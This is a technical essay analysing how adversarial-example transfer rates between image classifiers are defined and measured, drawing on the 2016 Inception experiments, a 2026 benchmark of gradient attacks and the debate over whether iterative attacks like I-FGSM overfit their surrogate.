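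The errors a network already makes on clean photographs add almost nothing to a targeted transfer rate. If a network misclassified 22% of clean photographs and its errors fell evenly over the 999 wrong classes of ImageNet, it would assign a given wrong class to about 0.02% of them. Real errors tend to fall on classes similar to the correct one, so a dissimilar class would come up even less often. General damage to the image is also unlikely to produce one particular label, which is why Wang and colleagues add targeted attacks to their tests at a budget of 16.

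*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) uses "targeted" differently, for a transfer in which the two models give the adversarial image the same label, whether or not anyone chose that label beforehand. The paper also compares each model's label for the adversarial image with that model's label for the original image, not with the true label. If a model labels a husky as a wolf and, after the attack, as a sofa, the image can count as a transfer. The conditional rate would exclude it because the model misclassified the original image.

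The 2016 papers count any wrong label as a transfer for the least-likely-class method, so a transfer rate of 13% means that the target model gave 13% of the images a wrong label, which need not be the least likely class.

### The Inception experiments of 2016

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports the conditional and raw rates for the same models and attacks, so the two definitions can be compared directly. The experiments used four networks. A and B were Inception v3 networks trained from different random starting weights and with the training images in a different order. C was an Inception v3 with a different activation function (the simple non-linear operation between layers), and D was the larger Inception v4. For each attack and each pair of networks, Kurakin and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs at random and altered them with a budget of 16. The table shows the results for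 images made on A and classified by B.

| Measure, from A to B | FGSM | I-FGSM | Least-likely-class method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional rate, top-1 | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Raw rate, top-1 | 52% | 51% | 32% |
| Conditional rate, top-5 | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Raw rate, top-5 | 28% | 17% | 12% |

FGSM's conditional top-1 transfer rate is ten points higher than I-FGSM's, but their raw rates are level. The least-likely-class method's rate rises by 19 points when the raw definition replaces the conditional one.

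The paper does not report the counts behind these percentages, but a reader can estimate them by assuming that A misclassified about 22 of every 100 clean photographs, since an ordinary Inception v3 network in the same paper misclassified 21.6%. After the FGSM attack, A misclassified 65 of every 100. If the 22 clean errors were still errors, the attack turned 65 − 22 = 43 correct classifications into errors. B misclassified 56% of those 43, or about 24. The same calculation gives (78 − 22) × 0.46 ≈ 26 for I-FGSM and (100 − 22) × 0.13 ≈ 10 for the least-likely-class method.

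| Of every 100 photographs (approximate) | FGSM | I-FGSM | Least-likely-class method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong after the attack | 65 | 78 | 100 |
| A right before and wrong after | 43 | 56 | 78 |
| A right before and wrong after, and B wrong too | 24 | 26 | 10 |
| B wrong, all photographs | 52 | 51 | 32 |
| B wrong, but A not fooled by the attack | 28 | 25 | 22 |

I-FGSM fooled A on more photographs than FGSM did, but a smaller share of those images also fooled B. Its transfer rate is therefore lower here, although about as many of its images fooled both A and B. The rate matters more to an attacker who has plenty of photographs and is penalized for each failed submission, while the count matters more when the set of photographs is fixed.

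For the least-likely-class method, most of the 32% is clean error. A misclassified practically every image after this attack, so the conditional rate excludes only the 22 photographs that A got wrong when clean. B misclassified nearly all of those as well. B's own clean error also suggests that the attack had a small effect. B has the same design as A and should also misclassify about 22% of clean photographs, which leaves about 10 points for the attack.

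In the bottom row, B misclassified 28 photographs on which FGSM had not fooled A. A had only 22 clean errors, so it must still have labelled at least six of the 28 correctly after the attack. Some of these may have been clean errors of B's. An attacker who first tests images on the surrogate discards such photographs.

The equation for clean error also gives a rough target-filtered rate. Subtracting 22 percentage points from the raw rate and dividing by 0.78 gives 38% for FGSM, 37% for I-FGSM and 13% for the least-likely-class method.

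### How far to trust the reconstruction

These counts are approximate because they assume that every image A mislabelled before an attack stayed mislabelled after it. That assumption is safe for the least-likely-class method, since A got almost everything wrong afterwards. It is less certain for FGSM, whose one large step could accidentally move a mislabelled image into the right class. If that happened to 4 of the 22 mislabelled images, FGSM would have fooled A on 47 photographs instead of 43, and 26 would have carried over, the same as for I-FGSM, so the gap between 24 and 26 is too small to mean anything.

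The choice of A and B also makes I-FGSM look better than it does in most pairs. The same calculation works for the nine pairs in which A, B or C is the surrogate, because the paper gives clean accuracy for both kinds of Inception v3 but not for Inception v4. I-FGSM matches or slightly beats FGSM only from A to B and from A to C. In the other seven pairs, FGSM carries over about 2 to 8 more photographs in every 100. Averaged over the nine pairs, about 25 photographs in 100 carry over with FGSM, 22 with I-FGSM and 9 with the least-likely-class method. The conditional rates average 55%, 39% and 12%, so FGSM's 16-point lead over I-FGSM in the rate corresponds to about three photographs in 100.

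Kurakin and colleagues write that the raw error rates behave in the same way as the conditional ones. The methods do keep the same order, with FGSM having the highest raw top-1 rate and the least-likely-class method the lowest for all twelve pairs of different networks. The gaps between methods are less similar. FGSM's average lead over I-FGSM is about 15 points by the conditional rate but 5 by the raw rate.

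A conditional rate can also rise either because more images carry over to the target or because fewer fool the surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues checked which explained the higher rate at a larger budget. When they raised the budget from 8 to 16 between two Inception v3 networks, the number of images that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1%, but the number that carried over grew by more than 20%, so the higher rate did reflect more errors on the target.

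### What top-5 scoring changes

Under top-5 scoring, FGSM again has the higher transfer rate by both definitions. The conditional rate is 50% for FGSM and 15% for I-FGSM, and the raw rate is 28% for FGSM and 17% for I-FGSM. FGSM also has the higher count. With a clean top-5 error of 6%, about 20 photographs in 100 fool A and carry over to B with FGSM, and 10 or 11 with I-FGSM. FGSM leads for all twelve pairs of A and B, by 23 to 36 points in the conditional rate and by 6 to 12 points in the raw rate.

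The reason lies in how wrong the target is. When I-FGSM fooled A, it nearly always drove the true class out of A's top five, but on B it did so for only 17 of the 51 photographs per hundred that B misclassified. With FGSM, the figure on B was 28 of 52. On clean photographs, an Inception v3 network leaves the true class out of the top five in 6 of its 22 errors, which is not far from the proportion for I-FGSM on B. Many of I-FGSM's errors on B are therefore near misses, with the true class only a few places down. (Some researchers record the rank of the true class directly.)

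The better scoring rule depends on the use. Top-1 error describes the harm to a system that acts on a single label, since the system fails whenever that label is wrong. But an attacker who wants to do more than make a model confuse two similar dog breeds learns more from top-5 error, and by that measure I-FGSM did much worse than FGSM in 2016.

### One name for different fractions

The same name can refer to different fractions. Gu and colleagues define "fooling rate" in two ways in their survey. In the list of terms, it is the share of images that the target misclassifies, which is the raw rate. In the section on evaluation, it is Q/P, where P is the number of adversarial images that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the target.

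Q/P still depends on whether an image counts as fooling a surrogate that had already misclassified the clean version. For the least-likely-class method from A to B, Q/P is 13% if an image counts only when the attack turns a correct classification into a wrong one. If every misclassified image counts, P is practically the whole set and Q/P is 32%, the same as the raw rate.

Other papers report both kinds of measure under separate names. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) gives untargeted and targeted "transfer rates", computed only on images that succeeded on the surrogate, alongside the plain error and plain targeted success. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) pairs a conditional "transfer rate" with a "transfer accuracy", which is one minus the raw rate. A more effective attack should raise the transfer rate and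 lower the transfer accuracy. The conditional rate had been in print since 2016, although the 2023 paper claims to be the first to use a transfer rate.

### Sampling error

A rate measured on 1,000 photographs would come out slightly differently on another 1,000. If the true rate is p and the sample has n photographs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 50% and 1,000 photographs, this is 1.6 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, or ±3 points. With the 50,000 photographs of the full ImageNet validation set, the interval would be ±0.4 points.

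Conditional rates are less precise than they would be with all 1,000 photographs, because the filter reduces the sample. The 56% rate for FGSM from A to B is based on only about 430 photographs, which gives an interval of ±5 percentage points. The interval for I-FGSM is ±4 points. Kurakin and colleagues give confidence intervals for a different comparison, which used all 50,000 photographs, but not for the transfer rates.

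A difference between two rates is less certain than either rate alone. The 2016 experiments ran separately for each attack, so we can treat their samples as independent. Two raw rates near 50% must then differ by more than about 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap from A to B, 52% for FGSM against 51% for I-FGSM, is far too small, as are six of the other eleven raw top-1 gaps between the two attacks. The remaining five, of 5 to 10 points, are large enough, though the gaps of 5 only barely. All twelve gaps favour FGSM, and chance alone would rarely produce that, even allowing for the networks the pairs share. FGSM's small lead in the raw rate is therefore probably real, but its size for any one pair is uncertain.

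Sampling error cannot explain the larger differences. The ten-point gap in the conditional rate from A to B has an interval of about ±6 points, and the eleven-point gap in the raw top-5 rate has an interval of about ±4 points. Sampling error also cannot explain the low rates of the least-likely-class method.

The 2026 benchmark reports its rates to a tenth of a point, which is one photograph out of 1,000. It tests every attack on the same photographs, so its comparisons are more precise than comparisons between separate samples. How precise they are depends on how often two attacks have different outcomes on the same photograph. Suppose two attacks differ on 40 photographs, with one succeeding on 25 of these and the other on 15. Their rates are one point apart, but the interval for the difference is about ±1.2 points, so the lead may be luck.

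Smaller experiments leave still more room for chance. Liu and colleagues used 100 photographs, so a rate of 50% has an interval of ±10 points. They noted that images made on one ResNet do not necessarily transfer better to another ResNet than images made on a different kind of network. In their example, ResNet-50 correctly classified 17% of the images made on VGG-16, compared with 18% of those made on ResNet-152 and 21% of those made on ResNet-101. These are differences of one and four photographs.

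## How far white-box success and transfer come apart

The claim that white-box success does not predict transfer can mean three things. The first is that an attack that fools the surrogate more often than another attack does not necessarily fool the target more often. The second is that images made on an easily fooled surrogate do not necessarily fool other networks. The third is that an image the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence may be no more likely to fool the target than one it barely misclassifies. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, an attack might transfer poorly overall but still transfer best on the photographs where the surrogate was most confident in its mistake.

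A test of the claim about attacks must change only the attack and keep the surrogate, the targets and the photographs the same. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* does this for 27 gradient-based attacks, including FGSM and I-FGSM.

### FGSM and I-FGSM on twelve unseen models

The benchmark generates all of these images on ResNet-50 from the same 1,000 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16. I-FGSM takes ten steps of 1.6. Twelve other models then classify the images.

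Seven of the twelve had ordinary training. VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, which pass small filters over the image. ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin are vision transformers, which split the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The remaining five are defences. AT is an adversarially trained network, and RS (randomized smoothing) takes a vote over predictions for many noisy copies of the image. HGD, NRP and DiffPure are designed to remove the perturbation before classification.

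The scores are raw rates, clean errors included.

| Model | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| PiT | 14.1% | 11.7% |
| Visformer | 18.7% | 14.4% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% |
| AT | 40.0% | 39.7% |
| HGD | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| RS | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| NRP | 53.1% | 42.3% |
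| DiffPure | 15.8% | 8.7% |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate twice as often as FGSM does, but it scores lower on all twelve other models. Over the seven ordinary targets, the mean score is 28.5% for FGSM and 19.6% for I-FGSM. The gap is about 16 points on the three convolutional networks and 4 points on the four transformers, where both attacks score low. I-FGSM has the lowest score of all 27 attacks on each of the twelve targets.

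Clean error cannot explain this gap, because both attacks start from the same photographs and are tested on the same target models. It does make the gap look smaller in relative terms. If VGG-16 misclassifies 20% of the clean photographs, for example, and those errors persist after the attack, then FGSM adds about 35 points and I-FGSM about 17, a ratio of about two to one. The ratio between the raw scores of 54.6% and 36.5% is about three to two.

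A conditional transfer rate, which counts only the images that fooled ResNet-50, would probably widen FGSM's lead. It would discard about half of FGSM's images and almost none of I-FGSM's, and the discarded images are likely to be weaker on other networks too.

FGSM fools VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50, even though it used ResNet-50's gradients. Part of the difference may come from errors on unperturbed images, and VGG-16 may also be more fragile. The benchmark recommends newer ResNet-50 weights, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and resist attack better than the older ones. If the benchmark's own surrogate used the newer weights, that would help explain why FGSM fooled it on only 49.2% of images.

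### What the averages hide

The benchmark's averages for the two attacks, 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM, understate FGSM's advantage in transfer because they cover all thirteen models, including the surrogate, ResNet-50. I-FGSM leads by 50.4 points on ResNet-50, which adds almost 4 points to its average relative to FGSM's. Without the surrogate, the averages are 28.7% for FGSM and 21.7% for I-FGSM, and the gap grows from 2.6 points to 7.

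Excluding the surrogate from the average also changes the order of some attacks. Two later I-FGSM variants have printed averages of 31.4% and 32.3%, above FGSM's 30.3%, but on the twelve unseen models alone they average about 26% and 27%, which is below FGSM. The printed averages make both variants appear to transfer better than FGSM, when they only fool the surrogate more often.

The adversarially trained model distorts the averages differently, because 18 of the 27 attacks score between 39% and 43% on it. The model comes from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which reports the clean error on ImageNet as a whole, a figure the benchmark leaves out. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images made by FGSM with a random start, once with a budget of 2 and once with 4. The first version misclassified 39.1% of clean images and the second 44.55%.

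The benchmark does not specify which version it used. If it was the first, I-FGSM's 39.7% is almost entirely clean error. If it was the second, the 1,000 photographs must be easier than ImageNet as a whole, because a clean error of 44.55% would be higher than the 39.7% measured after the attack. Another attack in the benchmark, which uses a trained image generator, scores only 38.4% on this model, so clean error on these photographs is unlikely to be much above 38% unless that attack corrected many of the model's mistakes.

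The model is not especially hard to fool for an attacker who has its weights. Wong and colleagues attacked the version trained with a budget of 2, using PGD with the same budget, 50 steps and ten random restarts, and raised its error rate from 39.1% to 56.6%. I-FGSM images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 were far less effective, even with eight times the budget. The two networks share an architecture, but this did not help the attack much here.

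### A measure at its ceiling

FGSM is the only one of the 27 attacks that takes a single step, and the only one that often fails on the surrogate, ResNet-50. The other 26 fool the surrogate on 95.5% to 100% of the images, a spread of less than 5 points. Their printed average success rates, which include the surrogate, range from 27.7% to 77.5%. Without the surrogate, the averages range from 21.7% to 75.7%, a spread of 54 points.

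Eight of these attacks fooled ResNet-50 on all 1,000 images, yet their average success rates on the unseen models range from 34.9% to 50.9%. White-box success cannot separate these eight attacks, and it barely separates the rest. An attack with no failures in 1,000 tries could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, so a score of 99.8% is not clearly worse than one of 100%.

The white-box success rate has a ceiling because it counts only whether the surrogate mislabels each image. Two attacks can both make the surrogate mislabel the same photograph, even if one moves it just past the border of its true class and the other moves it far beyond, or if both move it equally far but in different directions. Another network has different borders, so it may mislabel one of these images and not the other.

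White-box success rates stop being informative about transfer once nearly every image fools the surrogate, as with the 26 attacks, but white-box success may still matter at lower rates. Testing this requires attacks that fail more often on the surrogate, and the benchmark includes some targeted attacks that do. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, sixteen of the targeted attacks have white-box success rates ranging from 14.2% to 100%.

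| White-box rate on ResNet-50 | Number of targeted attacks | Average on the twelve other models |
|---|---|---|
| 97% or more | 10 | 3.4% to 53.0% |
| 84.4% | 1 | 33.8% |
| Below 60% | 5 | 0.6% to 11.2% |

All five attacks that often failed on the surrogate also transferred poorly. This is expected, since a change that cannot produce the target label on the network that supplied its gradients is unlikely to produce it on another. Transfer rates varied widely among attacks with high white-box rates. Two attacks that reached the target label on ResNet-50 every time averaged 3.4% and 53.0% on other networks.

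Five weak attacks provide little evidence, and at least two of them were designed for untargeted use, which could explain why those two failed on both the surrogate and other models. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if targeted transfer usually requires success on the surrogate but also much more.

### Is the relation inverse?

Some of the 2016 results suggest that the better an attack fools its surrogate, the worse it transfers. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, the least-likely-class method fooled the surrogate most often but transferred least, and FGSM did the reverse. Kurakin and colleagues wrote that there "might be an inverse relationship" but said they had not studied it further. They also noted that the attacks that adversarial training fails to stop are the ones that transfer less.

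The suggestion that white-box success and transfer are inversely related rested on three attacks. Even if the two rankings were unrelated, three attacks would fall into exactly opposite orders one time in six. The experiment covered twelve pairs of different networks, which makes the observed order more reliable but doesn't show whether a fourth attack would fit the pattern.

The 2026 results contain many more counterexamples. Leaving out FGSM and plain I-FGSM, the table of gradient-based attacks has 25 entries. All 25 fool ResNet-50 far more often than FGSM does, and 23 also fool the twelve unseen models more often on average. Even one attack that does both would contradict an inverse law. The benchmark describes these methods as changes to how the attack computes or uses its gradients, and nearly all still build up the perturbation over several steps. Repeated steps therefore do not in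 themselves prevent transfer, and the 2016 paper's advice that single-step attacks are best against unseen models no longer holds.

Multi-step attacks that fool the surrogate slightly less often show a weak tendency to transfer better. Six of the 26 fool the surrogate, ResNet-50, on less than 99% of images, and they average 61% on the unseen models, compared with 41% for the other twenty. Several of the six compute gradients at points around the current image as well as at the image itself, which may slightly reduce their success on ResNet-50 but produce changes that work on more models. However, the attack with the highest average on the unseen models, 75.7%, is one of the other twenty and has a white-box rate of 99.3%.

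There is also a problem of selection. Researchers publish a new transfer attack because it transfers better than older ones, and a method that did well on the surrogate and badly elsewhere would rarely get a paper of its own. That doesn't weaken the counterexamples, since one is enough to refute a law. It does mean that a trend across published attacks says little about attacks in general. (The two means above treat the 26 attacks as if they were independent inventions, and many are close relatives.)

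I would put the inverse relation down as a fair description of three early attacks, and not as a rule.

### The same network through a camera

For an experiment in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues used the same Inception v3 network as both surrogate and target. They made adversarial images on the network, printed them, photographed the prints and gave it the photographs, so only the way the images reached the network changed.

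They printed clean and adversarial versions side by side on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5x phone in ordinary indoor light. They held the phone by hand and did not carefully control angle or distance, because they wanted the small variations that might spoil a delicate perturbation. Codes in the corners of each sheet let software find the images, correct the perspective and crop them. They discarded any photograph in which the software could not find all four codes, which usually removed 3% to 6% of the images.

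Their measure was again the destruction rate. With S for the network's label, as before, and P(x′) for the photograph of the printed image x′, it is

destruction rate = #{S(x) = y, S(x′) ≠ y, S(P(x′)) = y} / #{S(x) = y, S(x′) ≠ y}

The destruction rate has the same denominator as the conditional transfer rate, so one minus the destruction rate is a conditional transfer rate whose target is the camera plus the original network.

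For each attack and budget, Kurakin and colleagues used 102 randomly chosen photographs and 102 selected ones. They selected photographs that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, with a probability of at least 0.8 for the wrong label and the true class outside the top five. The table gives top-1 destruction rates, with random photographs first and selected ones second.

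| Budget | FGSM | I-FGSM | Least-likely-class method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% / 49.5% | 71.7% / 80.8% | 82.1% / 93.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% / 32.4% | 52.4% / 77.5% | 90.3% / 91.9% |
| 8 | 33.3% / 14.6% | 52.1% / 64.7% | 86.3% / 88.9% |
| 16 | 12.5% / 5.1% | 40.4% / 60.0% | 72.2% / 87.5% |

At a budget of 16, printing and photographing stopped one in eight of the successful FGSM images from fooling the classifier, along with two in five of the I-FGSM images and nearly three in four of the least-likely-class images. For random photographs, the rates for FGSM and I-FGSM come from only about 50 images each. The 28-point difference between them has an interval of roughly ±17 points, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. At a budget of 4, the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

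Printing and photographing the images reversed the order of the attacks by raw error rate. At a budget of 16, the network misclassified 63.7% of the digital FGSM images, 71.6% of the I-FGSM images and 99.0% of the least-likely-class images. For the photographs, the rates were 63.6%, 51.0% and 40.0%. Some of these errors came from the camera, since the network also misclassified 20% to 29% of the photographed clean images. Subtracting the clean-image error rates leaves about 43 percentage points for FGSM, 24 for I-FGSM and 11 for the least-likely-class method.

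At every budget, selecting the images that fooled the network most confidently lowered FGSM's destruction rate and raised the rates of both iterative methods. With I-FGSM at a budget of 16, the network misclassified 40% of the selected images when it saw them through the camera, against 51% of randomly chosen ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", meaning pixel changes that work only in exact combination, and that the camera breaks the combination.

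The choice of photographs may account for some of the contrast. FGSM drives the true class out of the top five less often than I-FGSM does, so fewer photographs pass its filter, and those that do may be ones the network easily confuses. Consistent with this, at a budget of 16, the network misclassified 18% of the clean photographs selected for FGSM after the camera captured them, but only 7% of those selected for I-FGSM. This would help to explain why selection favoured FGSM, but not why I-FGSM images became more fragile.

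I-FGSM's images were easier to disrupt than FGSM's even for the network that produced them. That network's weights never changed, so a mismatch between two models cannot explain the weakness. But an attack on another model through a web service involves no camera, so we cannot conclude from this experiment that the same fragility causes the losses in the 2026 table. FGSM also changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, while I-FGSM changes many of them by less, so the camera may have had less perturbation to erase in I-FGSM's images. Kurakin and colleagues showed several prints to a phone app that ran a different classifier, and the app mislabelled them, but they reported no rate for this test.

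## Overfitting to the surrogate, or too small a perturbation

I-FGSM images usually transfer worse than FGSM images, and there are two competing explanations. The repeated steps may overfit the image to the surrogate, or they may partly cancel, so that I-FGSM changes the image less than FGSM does under the same budget. Adding steps without making each one smaller can help distinguish these explanations. Transfer should then fall if overfitting is the cause, and rise if the perturbation was too small.

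### The overfitting argument

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that new examples lack. Its error on the training examples keeps falling, while its error on new ones levels off or rises. Dong and colleagues apply this idea to adversarial images by treating an attack as a kind of training in which the attacker adjusts pixel values instead of weights. The surrogate takes the place of the training data and the target takes the place of new data, so attacking one surrogate resembles training on a single example.

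The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each further step fits the image more closely to the surrogate's parameters.
2. What the image fits that closely is peculiar to the surrogate.
3. So further steps make the image transfer worse.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because every step follows the surrogate's own gradient. The second is less obvious. Dong and colleagues support it by arguing that two networks learn similar boundaries between classes, but one may also err in small regions near a photograph where the other does not. An attack that follows one network's gradient can get stuck in a region where only that network errs.

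Even if both premises hold, the transfer rate falls only if the later steps undo part of the change that the early steps found. If the early steps find a change that works on many models, and the later steps only add changes that work on the surrogate, the rate would level off.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues suggested as one possible explanation that "iterative methods tend to overfit to specific network parameters". A year later, Dong and colleagues adopted this conjecture and added that FGSM underfits because its linear approximation fails at larger distances. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) stated it as the reason for the trade-off, writing that single-step attacks underfit the surrogate and iterative attacks overfit it.

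Xie and colleagues used 5,000 photographs that all seven of their networks classified correctly, with a maximum perturbation of 15 and a step size of 1. On the surrogate, Inception v3, FGSM succeeded on 64.6% of images and I-FGSM on 99.9%. When the same adversarial images were tested on Inception v4, the success rate was 23.5% for FGSM and 14.8% for I-FGSM. FGSM had the higher success rate for all 24 pairs of a surrogate and a different target. These results confirm the difference that the argument is meant to explain, but they don't test the explanation, because FGSM and I-FGSM differ in the number of steps, the size of each step and the total change to the image.

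### Steps that cancel

Take the usual setting of ten steps of 1.6 with a budget of 16. If the gradient at some pixel value is positive seven times and negative three times, the value ends

(7 − 3) × 1.6 = 6.4

away from its start. FGSM moves the same value by 16. In the 2016 setting of twenty steps of 1, the same proportion of signs gives 14 steps up and 6 down, which leaves the value 8 from its start.

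The L2 norm measures the size of the whole perturbation as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A pixel value that moves by 6.4 adds about 41 to the sum, while one that moves by 16 adds 256. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value to the edge of its range, so its perturbation has practically the largest L2 norm that the budget allows, and I-FGSM can at best equal it.

The loss from cancellation depends on how the attacker sets the step size. Suppose that the gradient at a pixel value is positive with probability 0.7, independently at each step, and that the attacker sets α = 16/T. The root-mean-square change then falls from 16 with one step to 12.2 with two, 9.2 with five and 7.9 with ten. If the attacker instead keeps the step size at 1.6, the perturbation grows with more steps. For example, 14 steps up and 6 down leave the value 12.8 from its start, twice the 6.4 that results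 from 7 up and 3 down.

Real gradient signs are not independent from one step to the next, so these numbers only illustrate the effect. But they show why an experiment on the number of steps has to control the step size.

### Dong and colleagues' step-count experiment

Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with a budget of 16 and between 1 and 10 steps, then tested the images on three other networks. I-FGSM's transfer rate gradually fell as the number of steps rose. In their main results, going from one step (FGSM) to ten (their standard I-FGSM) lowered the rate from 28.2% to 22.8% on Inception v4, from 26.2% to 19.9% on Inception-ResNet v2 and from 25.3% to 16.2% on ResNet-152. They took the decline as proof that iterative attacks overfit.

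Their description of this experiment gives no step size, but the algorithm in the same paper sets α = ε/T, which would shrink the step from 16 with one iteration to 1.6 with ten. The transfer rates also suggest that the step size shrank. With a constant step of 1.6, the one-step attack would have changed each pixel value by only 1.6, and the transfer rate would almost certainly have started low and risen.

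The number of steps rose while the size of each step fell, and the perturbation probably shrank. A smaller perturbation could have caused the decline in transfer rate without any overfitting, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

Over the same range, Dong and colleagues also tested I-FGSM with momentum, which carries part of each earlier gradient into the next step. It fooled the surrogate just as often, yet its transfer rate stayed high. This result does not show that momentum works by preventing overfitting, because momentum also makes successive steps point in more similar directions. Dong and colleagues measured that similarity and acknowledged that it gives the perturbation a larger L2 norm, which may help transfer.

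Their main table also has two exceptions to the rule that I-FGSM transfers worse than FGSM. Among the 24 pairs of different networks, I-FGSM did better from Inception v4 to Inception v3 (35.8% against 32.7%) and from Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v3 (37.8% against 32.6%).

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, found the same decline from Inception v3 to Inception v4. To find the cause, they compared the internal activations of VGG-16 on clean and altered images. The difference shrank as I-FGSM took more steps, which they attributed to overfitting. But they too describe I-FGSM with α = ε/T, and a smaller perturbation should disturb VGG-16 less whether or not it had overfitted to Inception v3.

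### Larger budgets

In another experiment by Dong and colleagues, transfer improved as the number of steps increased. They raised the perturbation limit from 1 to 40 and kept the step size at 1, so the number of steps grew in proportion. I-FGSM soon fooled Inception v3 every time, while its success rate on ResNet-152 kept rising roughly linearly.

Kurakin and colleagues had already found that transfer between two Inception v3 networks rose with the perturbation budget for every attack they tested. When the budget increased from 8 to 16, more than 20% more images transferred, but the number of steps also doubled.

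A larger budget allows a larger change, which helps even FGSM, with its single step, so these experiments don't show that extra steps help in themselves. They do rule out the simplest version of the overfitting argument, that more steps worsen transfer whatever else changes. Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps in both of their experiments. Transfer fell in the one where the step size very probably shrank and improved in the one where it didn't.

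### Varying step size and step count separately

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) supplied the missing control in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* by varying the step size and the number of steps separately. They made adversarial images on ResNet-50 from 1,000 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16. Increasing either the step size or the number of steps while holding the other fixed raised the transfer rate, and larger steps helped most when there were few of them. With enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. Tests with variants of I-FGSM, including the one with momentum, gave similar results. As the number of steps grew, the transfer rate eventually levelled off but did not collapse.

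Most of their later experiments use 20 steps of 4. A pixel value can then move up to 80 in total, five times the budget, so it can recover from many steps in the opposite direction. With these settings, I-FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 76.4% of images, MobileNet-v2 on 77.3% and Inception v3 on 34.8%. In the 2026 benchmark, ten steps of 1.6 on a ResNet-50 gave 36.5%, 33.6% and 17.7%. The photographs differ, and the network weights may too, so the settings may not explain the whole gap. Still, the rates are roughly twice as high, so the usual ten-step figures may not be the limit of what I-FGSM can do.

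Zhang and colleagues found a close positive correlation between I-FGSM's transfer rate and the L2 norm of the perturbation. They add that size cannot be the only cause, because I-FGSM can overtake FGSM despite having a smaller norm. The correlation also does not show how much size contributes, because taking more steps of a fixed size both enlarges the perturbation and gives the attack more chances to correct its direction.

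An experiment with several surrogates also shows that the direction of the perturbation matters. Dong and colleagues made images on three networks at once, by averaging the networks' scores, and tested them on a fourth. I-FGSM had a higher success rate than FGSM on both Inception v3 (72.1% against 45.7%) and ResNet-152 (43.5% against 35.9%). It used the usual ten steps, and its perturbation could not have been larger than FGSM's. Perturbation size alone can't explain this reversal, but overfitting can, because three surrogates are more training data than one, so a close fit to them is more likely to work on other networks.

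In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that I-FGSM overfits because it takes too few steps, but in the conference version they attribute the overfitting to the step size. Their measurements support either wording, since a pixel value can change by at most α × T, the step size times the number of steps. But overfitting caused by too few steps is not overfitting in the usual sense, and the word here just means poor transfer.

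### Class rank

Because white-box success rates have a ceiling, Zhang and colleagues record the "interest class rank" instead. For an untargeted attack, this is the position of the true class when the network's classes are sorted from most to least probable. A rank of 1 means that the attack failed, and the largest possible rank on ImageNet is 1,000. If the true class has a rank of 20, the attack has succeeded by the top-1, top-5 and top-10 measures but not by the top-30 measure. The rank therefore replaces these separate measures. For a targeted attack, it is the rank of the chosen class, and lower is better.

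They also used the rank to compare losses. The ordinary cross-entropy loss mostly favours rivals that are already close. In their example with three classes, a network gives the true class a probability of 0.64 and the others 0.29 and 0.07. The gradient of the loss with respect to the three scores is (−0.36, 0.29, 0.07), so about four-fifths of the upward push goes to the nearer rival. This changes the label quickly but need not move the true class far down the ranking. A loss taken from the C&W attack pushes up only the nearest rival. Their "relative cross-entropy" loss subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes, which makes the gradient (−0.66, 0.33, 0.33) and pushes both rivals up equally.

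All three losses fooled ResNet-50 on every image. The table gives the mean rank of the true class and the share of images misclassified after 20 steps of size 4.

| Loss | Rank on ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Rank on DenseNet-121 | Error on DenseNet-121 | Rank on Inception v3 | Error on Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 390 | 14.8 | 76.5% | 5.5 | 34.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 34.2 | 75.4% | 7.5 | 34.8% |
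| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 72.1 | 75.8% | 13.4 | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues found that the loss that drove the true class furthest down on the surrogate also drove it furthest down on the targets, and the losses ranked in the same order on the other three networks they tested. They conclude that an attack's strength on the surrogate carries over to the targets, contrary to the belief that greater strength reduces transfer.

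The conclusion holds more for rank than for the misclassification rate. Between the weakest and the strongest loss, the mean rank on DenseNet-121 rose almost fivefold, but the share of misclassified images stayed at about 76%. An attacker who wants any wrong label therefore gained almost nothing. A minority of images can also raise the mean rank a great deal. The three losses push the image in different directions, so the strongest may transfer better because of the direction of the push rather than its strength.

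Random noise also removes much of the depth on the surrogate itself. When Zhang and colleagues added it to the finished images, the mean rank on ResNet-50 fell from 753 to 71 with cross-entropy and from 1,000 to 201 with relative cross-entropy. Their evidence is therefore still consistent with a weaker form of overfitting, in which most of the attack's effect on the surrogate does not transfer, even though a stronger attack transfers more.

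### Where further steps do harm

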